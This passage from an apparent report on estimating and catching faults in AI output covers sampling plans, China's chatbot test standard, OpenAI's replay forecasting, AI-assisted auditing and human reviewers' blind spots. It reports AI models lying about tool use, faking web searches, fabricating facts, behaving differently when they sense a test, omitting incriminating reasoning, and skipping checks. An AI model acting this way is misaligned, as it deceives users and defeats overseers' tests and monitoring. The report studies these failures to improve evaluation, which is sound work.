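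A publisher can also combine the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the human sample's fault rate according to whether the checker flags more or less of the full output than of that sample. According to the paper, the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

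No formula can correct for a checker that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but a person who read them confirmed 23 separate defects. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the recall. The rule of three can still put an upper bound on the gate's recall. The gate caught none of the 23 defects, so its recall was probably below 3/23, or 13 percent.

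The gate reported no failures because the developers had never connected it to the judgements of the language model assessing the chatbot. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. A publisher should feed a few known faults through the whole system before trusting a result of zero.

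Human readers miss faults too, so the rule of three needs a similar adjustment. If readers catch 80 percent of faults, the upper limit on the fault rate after a clean sample of 300 is 1 percent divided by 0.8, or 1.25 percent.

### China's 90 percent pass mark

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), includes a sampling plan and took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration with the authorities. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

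The standard's 31 types of risk fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of the state to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical information. An ordinary news summary that gives the wrong weekday would therefore probably count as acceptable.

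An appendix sets out how to test a service. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language and type of content the service offers, and updates it at least monthly. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses what it should and answers what it should. Testers then draw random samples:

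| Test | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Keywords, classifiers or similar tools judge the answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The service has to meet every requirement. The refusal tests are needed because a model that refused every question would produce no offensive answers and score 100 percent on the first two requirements. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, subjects on which a cautious developer might otherwise make it refuse every question.

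In acceptance-sampling terms, the human check is a plan with a sample of 1,000 and an acceptance number of 100. The binomial model gives these chances of passing it:

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A system that falls short at 89 percent thus passes about one time in six. If its developer could retest it with fresh questions, the system would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts. These figures assume a very large pool of questions. If the pool held exactly 2,000 questions and the model always answered a given question the same way, testers would be reading half of all its possible answers, and the chance of passing a single test would drop to about 9 percent.

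The smaller refusal tests are less precise. A model that refuses only 94 percent of the questions it should refuse would pass a 300-question sample more than a quarter of the time.

The software check adds less protection than you might expect from a test of 1,000 questions. Suppose 11 percent of answers are faulty, and the classifier catches 70 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of good answers. It would flag 9.5 percent of all answers on average, so the system would usually pass. Several of the screens that Hu and others tested missed more than 30 percent of faults.

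China's 90 percent pass mark for chatbots applies to answers to safety test questions, which the standard describes as capable of making the model produce risky outputs. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so the pass mark does not mean that one in ten answers they receive can be bad. The standard also defines model-generated content as the original output, before any other processing, so a screen may still stop a faulty answer from reaching the user. If one real request in 1,000 resembled the test questions and the model handled all the others well, a 10 percent fault rate on the test would mean one faulty answer in 10,000 in use, before any screening.

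The same standard requires a higher pass rate for training data, where people must find at least 96 percent of 4,000 sampled items acceptable. The higher rate makes sense because nobody picks those items to cause problems.

Kaur points out that a clean test puts no limit on the fault rate in use unless the test questions resemble what users ask. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur had no data on real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match those. But a publisher that wants to know what ordinary users will see has to sample from ordinary requests, for instance by replaying real conversations through the new model.

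## Testing a new model on realistic requests before release

The requests testers choose mostly determine what a release test can show. Testers can pick hard requests that earlier models handled badly to see how the new model behaves at its worst, or draw requests at random from real use to learn how often users will see a fault.

The same model can fail far more often on hard test requests than on typical ones. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, that GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to about 18 percent of the hard requests on harassment. For requests typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI estimated that 0.056 percent of answers, or about one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy.

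Hard requests don't even reliably show which faults are most common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the results of OpenAI's hard tests with what its models did after release. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4:

| Fault | Unsafe answers to hard requests | Faults in real use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
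| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 |

Violence looked more than twice as bad as sexual content in the hard test, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in actual use. GPT-5.4 also passed every hard request on extremism and non-violent crime, yet it produced content in both categories after release.

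Publishers still need to test new models on hard requests. If only one user in ten million asks a chatbot how to poison someone, a random sample of requests will almost certainly not include that one, even though the chatbot's answer matters a great deal.

### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating how often faults will occur, called Deployment Simulation. It has six steps:

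1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, along with the conversation leading up to each one.
2. Remove the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write a reply to the same message.
4. Search the new replies automatically for types of fault that nobody has listed yet.
5. Write and freeze a grader's instructions for each type of fault, then count the share of replies that the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
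6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Freezing the grader's instructions stops testers from adjusting them later to make the forecast look better. But comparing the forecast with what the same grader finds after release shows only whether the two match. If the grader misses half of all insults both times, the forecast could look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

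Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

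The graders looked for 20 types of fault. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate and unsafe advice on self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. One of these, "fabricated facts", covers only cases where the model's written reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue and the answer presents it as true anyway. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, doesn't count, so a publisher that wants to forecast factual errors would have to add a check of factual claims.

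Replaying past requests should be easier for the invented news service than for ChatGPT, because each summary depends only on its article and there is no earlier conversation to reproduce. The service could run last month's articles through the new model and apply its usual checks to the summaries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. OpenAI had hard tests for nine of the harmful-content categories, and the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard tests in seven. Three of the hard tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they found no faults in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten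 and the hard tests in seven.

The forecast rates were usually close enough to be useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all of them was no better. Some forecasts were excellent and others badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 answers show:

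| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools rose threefold, which a forecast based on the old rates would have missed. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information, more than tripled. The simulation had predicted that it would almost disappear, a forecast that was 21 times too low.

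OpenAI argues that the faults whose rates change a lot are the most important to forecast. The simulation gave better forecasts than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The argument is reasonable, but a publisher learns which rates changed that much only after release, too late to choose the better forecast.

The simulation's predicted increases matched GPT-5.2's actual rates more reliably than its predicted decreases. It predicted that nine faults would become more common, and eight did. It predicted that 11 would become less common, but five of those became more common. These results cover only one release, but they suggest that publishers should investigate any predicted increase and give little weight to a predicted decrease.

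To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model. Both the requests and the model matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. A publisher should therefore run its test through the same software, instructions and tools that its readers will use.

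The evidence that the forecast rates beat the hard tests is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then revised them in April after improving the simulation but before looking at the actual rates. After looking, they found and corrected an error that had made the hard tests seem worse. The simulation did better in six of nine categories in the final analysis, but the researchers caution against treating this as confirmation. The original March forecasts did not beat the hard tests by a statistically significant margin.

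### Faults that a replay can miss

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of its conversations for new types of fault. They assume that ten examples are enough for the search to find a new type, and calculate that it could reliably detect only types that occur in at least about one in 35,000 answers (0.00286 percent). At that rate, the sample would contain 20 examples on average and almost certainly at least ten. The rule of three would put the limit much lower, but only if the search could recognise a fault from a single example. By the researchers' standard, replaying 200,000 conversations before release could reliably detect only new faults that occur at least once in 10,000 answers. OpenAI puts the method's limit lower, at one in 200,000 messages.

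There is little evidence that the search would find every fault with ten examples. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new type of misbehaviour the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. A replay would have revealed it before release, but it was the most common deceptive behaviour the study found in GPT-5.1, so it was a fairly easy test.

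A replay also covers only one reply, in a conversation that the old model helped to shape, so it can't show how users will respond to the new model or what the new model will say next. Simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but a single reply is still a poor test for faults that build up slowly, such as reinforcing a user's delusion. OpenAI separately uses long conversations with simulated users to test how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

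Past requests may not resemble future ones. A news chatbot will get different questions on election night than in August, and a publisher launching its first chatbot has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during the period may explain some of the variation. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

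Realistic tests are harder when a chatbot uses tools, because a web search today will return different pages than it did last month. In tests of coding assistants, OpenAI has a second model imitate the results a tool would have returned. This model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the files from that time and records of past tool use. The researchers then asked another model to pick the real continuation from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulating model lacked these aids.

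OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because employees' requests differ from the public's.

Removing identifying details from conversations to protect users' privacy may distort a replay. The GPT-5.5 forecasts showed a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing these details caused some false alarms.

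### Models that recognise a test

A release test is misleading if the model behaves better during the test than it will in use. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning sometimes includes remarks about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as real use or a test. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. It correctly classified 99 to 100 percent of specially written tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

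A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily act on this during the test. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the questions from a mathematics competition as tests, but only 1.5 percent of its reasoning on them mentioned grading or oversight. That figure was 62 percent in tests designed to elicit deception or sabotage, and 0.12 percent in real conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, another model rated the influence of such remarks on GPT-5.2's decisions at about 50 on average in the deception and sabotage tests, and below 0.1 in real conversations.

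This is a good reason to prefer replayed conversations to invented scenarios, but not to OpenAI's hard requests, which also come from real conversations and, according to the company, don't have this problem.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested in its written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A model could therefore respond to signs of a test without showing it in its reasoning. Publishers can reduce this risk by making test items look exactly like real requests, with the same instructions, layout and mix of easy and hard cases.

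### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The users received free access and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

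The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private conversations. In 64 percent of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better, against 50 percent for guessing. They are accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to choose between two similar models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applied the method to five OpenAI models, using public conversations from WildChat. WildChat contains few of the long tasks with tools that people now give to models. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with such tasks. Those six include fabricated facts, hidden uncertainty and lying about tools, so the public data is least reliable for several of the faults most likely to mislead readers. It can still reveal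 new faults. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a similar rate in the WildChat replay and in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

Outside auditors also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar faults only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because an answer alone often doesn't show that the model's reasoning was less certain than the answer.

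Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat requests to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They warn that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary failings, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, rather than dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from OpenAI, its developer. Switching to a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

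A retailer or news organisation should be even more cautious about these forecasts, because the researchers checked them only against ChatGPT use. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting.

### Searching for new faults with AI help

A replay can find only faults that past requests trigger. In an exploratory audit, people try to provoke new ones. Park and colleagues built a workflow for auditing a shopping assistant. An auditor chooses a type of shopper, a product and a failure to look for, and the software suggests three messages. One suggestion was a question about which supplements could replace a medication that the shopper's mother couldn't afford. The auditor can send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and decides when to stop and review the draft report and the failures that a detector has flagged.

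The researchers tested this with 71 students, most of whom had never done such work. Each spent 12 minutes testing a shopping assistant with the AI tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the tools. On average, the share of a student's messages that provoked a failure rose from 4.0 percent without the tools to 14.2 percent with them. However, 35 of the students found no failures either way.

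Some of this gain may not be real, because the auditors themselves decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and with the AI tools they could see the detector's verdict. They rated 43 percent of replies as high or critical in severity with the tools, compared with 14 percent without them. The detector flagged 275 of 310 replies, and the auditors recorded the same type of failure as the detector for 96 percent of those, although they counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said that when working with the AI tools, they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

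The suggestions raised the average number of approaches each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. But as a group, the students had already tried every approach on the researchers' list without help. Six students said the suggestions had limited their own ideas. The AI tools and the shopping assistant also all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

Huang and colleagues saw similar effects when 24 people audited an image generator with Vipera. With AI suggestions, participants tried more prompts and criteria but saved fewer pieces of evidence. Participants always used the simplest version first, so fatigue or repetition may explain part of the drop. Many noticed mistakes in the automatic image labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many came to trust wrong results. AI help is therefore safer for suggesting what to test than for judging the results. A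 publisher should have auditors record their own verdict before seeing the software's.

Neither study's results can show how common a fault is, because the auditors were trying to cause failures. Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. These professionals wanted to know how much the auditors had tested, including failed attempts, and to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix. A publisher could save each successful attack as a hard test for later versions. It could then write a grader for that type of fault and add the grader to the next replay to estimate how often ordinary users will see the fault.

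## What human reviewers catch and miss

Experiments with doctors and online workers show that people often miss errors, even when checking is their only task. The figures given so far for the news service are based on the assumption that reviewers notice what is wrong with any faulty summary they open.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors were a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

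Twenty doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts that contained four errors, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 75 percent of them thought the drafts were safe to use.

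Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty AI draft unchanged. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited the text but left the error in. A publisher therefore can't treat an edit as evidence that somebody checked the facts.

These rates are rough because only 20 doctors took part. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be from 41 to 85 percent. All 20 worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves. Doctors may also be less careful when no real patient will read the reply, or more careful when researchers are watching. The simulation shows that experienced professionals can miss dangerous errors in fluent text, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

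Human review can be much more effective. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. One likely reason is that a misheard word often makes a sentence absurd, so the reviewer can notice the error without looking anything up.

### Faults that read well

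In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues measured which errors people notice. They paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

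| Type of error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks a rule in the instructions | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but workers had to understand them to catch the third type of error. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of workers handled it correctly. Specialists would probably have done better on both. The experiment used only ten tables, so the percentages depend heavily on which tables the researchers picked.

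Omissions are hard for both people and software to detect. In Biro's study, the draft about a sick child gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and 15 of the 20 doctors didn't flag what it had left out.

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, came out in May 2026 with 26 quotations that later proved faulty. Rosenbaum writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026) that the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors had challenged its citations. Dead links, false reference numbers and quotations without a source were easy to spot. The errors they missed read smoothly, including a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never made.

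The problem came to light when a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation. Rosenbaum first acknowledged "a handful" of bad quotations, according to the Miami Herald, and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He now believes that AI altered some of the quotations during editing. This is his own account, and he has an interest in how readers divide the blame. If he is right, AI could have changed a quotation after an editor had verified it. Someone should therefore check every quotation against its source after the last edit, however many people have already read the book.

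### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who receive suggestions with people who don't. Dell'Acqua and colleagues made this comparison with management consultants, using a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo gives their results:

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
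|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

Consultants with GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong than those without it, and those who also learned about prompting did worst. They may have trusted the model too much. Lijo points out that they may also have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment, and the published data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

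An experiment by Beck and colleagues shows how the design of a review task can affect automation bias. Half the workers, chosen at random, had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected an AI-suggested figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect. The workers with the extra step rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how strong automation bias is overall.

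They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. For a publisher, though, accepting a faulty summary is much worse than rejecting a good one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the items and another correct them. They didn't test this, but the news service could easily try it by letting reviewers reject a summary with one click and passing the repair to someone else.

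Two other changes made no meaningful difference. Workers were no more suspicious after starting with three wrong figures than after three correct ones, and offering a bonus to the most accurate 10 percent didn't improve accuracy. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the about 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the result. Still, the finding is a good reason to have people outside the team that built a system also review its output.

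### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with visual searches. In an early experiment with simulated luggage scans, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

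People might miss more targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Suppose a reviewer misses 16 percent of faulty items and wrongly flags 16 percent of good ones. If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to call anything faulty, misses might rise to 31 percent while false alarms fall to 7 percent, even though the reviewer's ability to tell good items from faulty ones hasn't changed.

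The evidence strongly favours the second explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

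Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

The effect is stronger when people learn after every item whether they were right, presumably because they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. Many reviewers of generated text get little such feedback, so they may be less affected. Without feedback, the opposite can even happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people counted more borderline cases as belonging to a category when it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a slur might similarly start to reject mild rudeness.

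At the news service, 31 percent of the summaries that the screen flags are faulty, so reviewers of those summaries see faults often. The risk of overlooking faults is greater for reviewers who read a random sample of the summaries that passed, where only about one in 1,000 is faulty. If they overlook half of those faults, the service will estimate that its screen misses 50 a day when it misses 100.

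The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, luggage scans, objects, shapes and letters, so they can't provide a figure for editors. An editor has to understand a text and often compare it with another, which is a different task from spotting a gun in a bag.

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports a different bias in people who review content for a living. Moderators judged headlines they had seen before to be more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Prompting them to consider accuracy protected them from this bias. A model may repeat the same false claim in many outputs, so a reviewer of generated text could come to find the claim familiar and judge it more accurate.

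### How long to keep looking

More checking time should help, but each extra minute is likely to find less than the one before. Lijo's model of checking expresses this with a formula from search theory:

chance of finding a fault = 1 − exp(−V/k)

Suppose a reviewer takes one minute, on average, to find a fault in a short news summary that has one. The reviewer would find 63 percent of faults within one minute, 86 percent within two and 95 percent within three. The news service gives its reviewers two minutes for each flagged summary, so they would approve about 122 of the 900 faulty summaries that the screen flags each day, which is more than the 100 that the screen misses.

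To work out how long checking is worthwhile, Lijo adds the cost of a missed fault. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, R the time it takes to repair a fault before publication, and c the time it takes to put one right afterwards. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later, which gives:

V = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (c − R)

With k at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, as before, q₀ is 0.85 percent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 percent of drafts are faulty, and about 4 minutes if 2 percent are. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts are published with a fault, because the reviewer checks less as the drafts improve. Under this model, better AI makes the work faster but doesn't make the published text more accurate until fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are faulty and the reviewer can stop checking.

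Reviewers who trust the AI too much check drafts faster but miss more faults. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes only 1 percent are. The reviewer will check each draft for less than a minute, and 8.5 percent of drafts will be published with a fault instead of 0.85 percent. This saves about 12 minutes a draft before publication but adds about 46 minutes of later corrections. Overestimating the fault rate by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes a draft, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate should assume a high one.

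Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the model's instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate of 3 percent instead, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Lijo then added an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

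As Lijo says, this experiment doesn't test people. The instructions also specified the penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so the model was partly just following the arithmetic it was given. Beck and colleagues' data on people are less clear. Workers' total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy, although those who took longer missed fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any fault, which won't happen if the reviewer doesn't understand the rule or can't see the source.

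### The cost in editing time

A careful review can take longer than writing the text yourself. In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations that compared AI-generated replies with the doctors' own. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. For a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking an acid reflux drug, the AI suggested adjusting her diet. Her doctor replaced this suggestion with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

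The researchers warn that doctors may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. They measured how much of the text needed changing but left measuring the time to later work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only if doctors have to edit less than 30 percent of the content. Adapting the AI to each doctor's style reduced the editing by 26 percent.

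Researchers who have measured time savings have found them small or inconsistent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds a reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that in real use clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and did not consistently save time.

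The amount of editing alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9 percent of the words in AI-drafted notes, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. The doctor at the low end may have received good drafts or may have barely read them.

### Planting faults for reviewers to find

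Adding known faults to a reviewer's work can counter the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers spread 50 extra screens with a known T among 250 ordinary ones, and circled the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without raising more false alarms.

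The planted items have to resemble the real faults. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and they improved most on the letter researchers planted more often. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked more at shapes similar to the planted letter but didn't inspect more shapes overall, which may explain this improvement. A news service that plants only wrong dates may therefore do little to help its reviewers notice missing context.

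Planting known faults also helps measure what share of faults reviewers catch. Airport scanning software inserts fake weapons into images of real bags, and screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to retrain. Suppose the news service adds 50 faulty summaries to a random sample of 500 that passed its screen, which raises the share of faulty items from about 0.1 to 9 percent. If reviewers find 40 of the 50, the service can estimate their recall at 80 percent and use that figure to correct its estimate of missed faults. It must also make sure the planted summaries can't be published.

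Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets are better than a second reader for the same amount of work. In one arrangement, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements, as in breast cancer screening in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person checked each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In a version with more realistic tumours, planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with tumours from images without them. Only seven pairs of readers took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

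In cancer screening, a false alarm frightens the patient and leads to more tests. A news service can resolve a false alarm in minutes, so it has more to gain from getting its reviewers to object more readily.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer, like a second screen, tends to miss the same faults as the first. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since one study found that pairing readers reduced the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, and another found that it didn't. In the second study, according to Chen and Howe, two searchers together missed about as many targets as the better one did alone.

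Biro's results suggest how much a second reviewer would help with generated text. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, but 15 of the 20 missed the child's diabetic emergency. If a clinic had picked two of these doctors at random to check that draft separately, the chance that both would miss it would have been 55 percent, compared with 75 percent for one doctor, which is a small improvement for twice the work.

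The two reviewers also need to work independently. If the second can see that the first approved an item, they may rely on that approval as well as on the draft. Even reviewers who never see each other's verdicts may make the same mistake because they read the same persuasive draft. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality for this reason, and a high Cohen's kappa can too.

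### Showing the source beside the claim

Putting the relevant passage next to each claim should make checking faster. In Lijo's model, this lowers k, the average time to find a fault. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts published with a fault falls from 0.85 to 0.42 percent. At a 10 percent fault rate, the ideal checking time also falls, from about 12 minutes to 8. Lijo hasn't tested these predictions.

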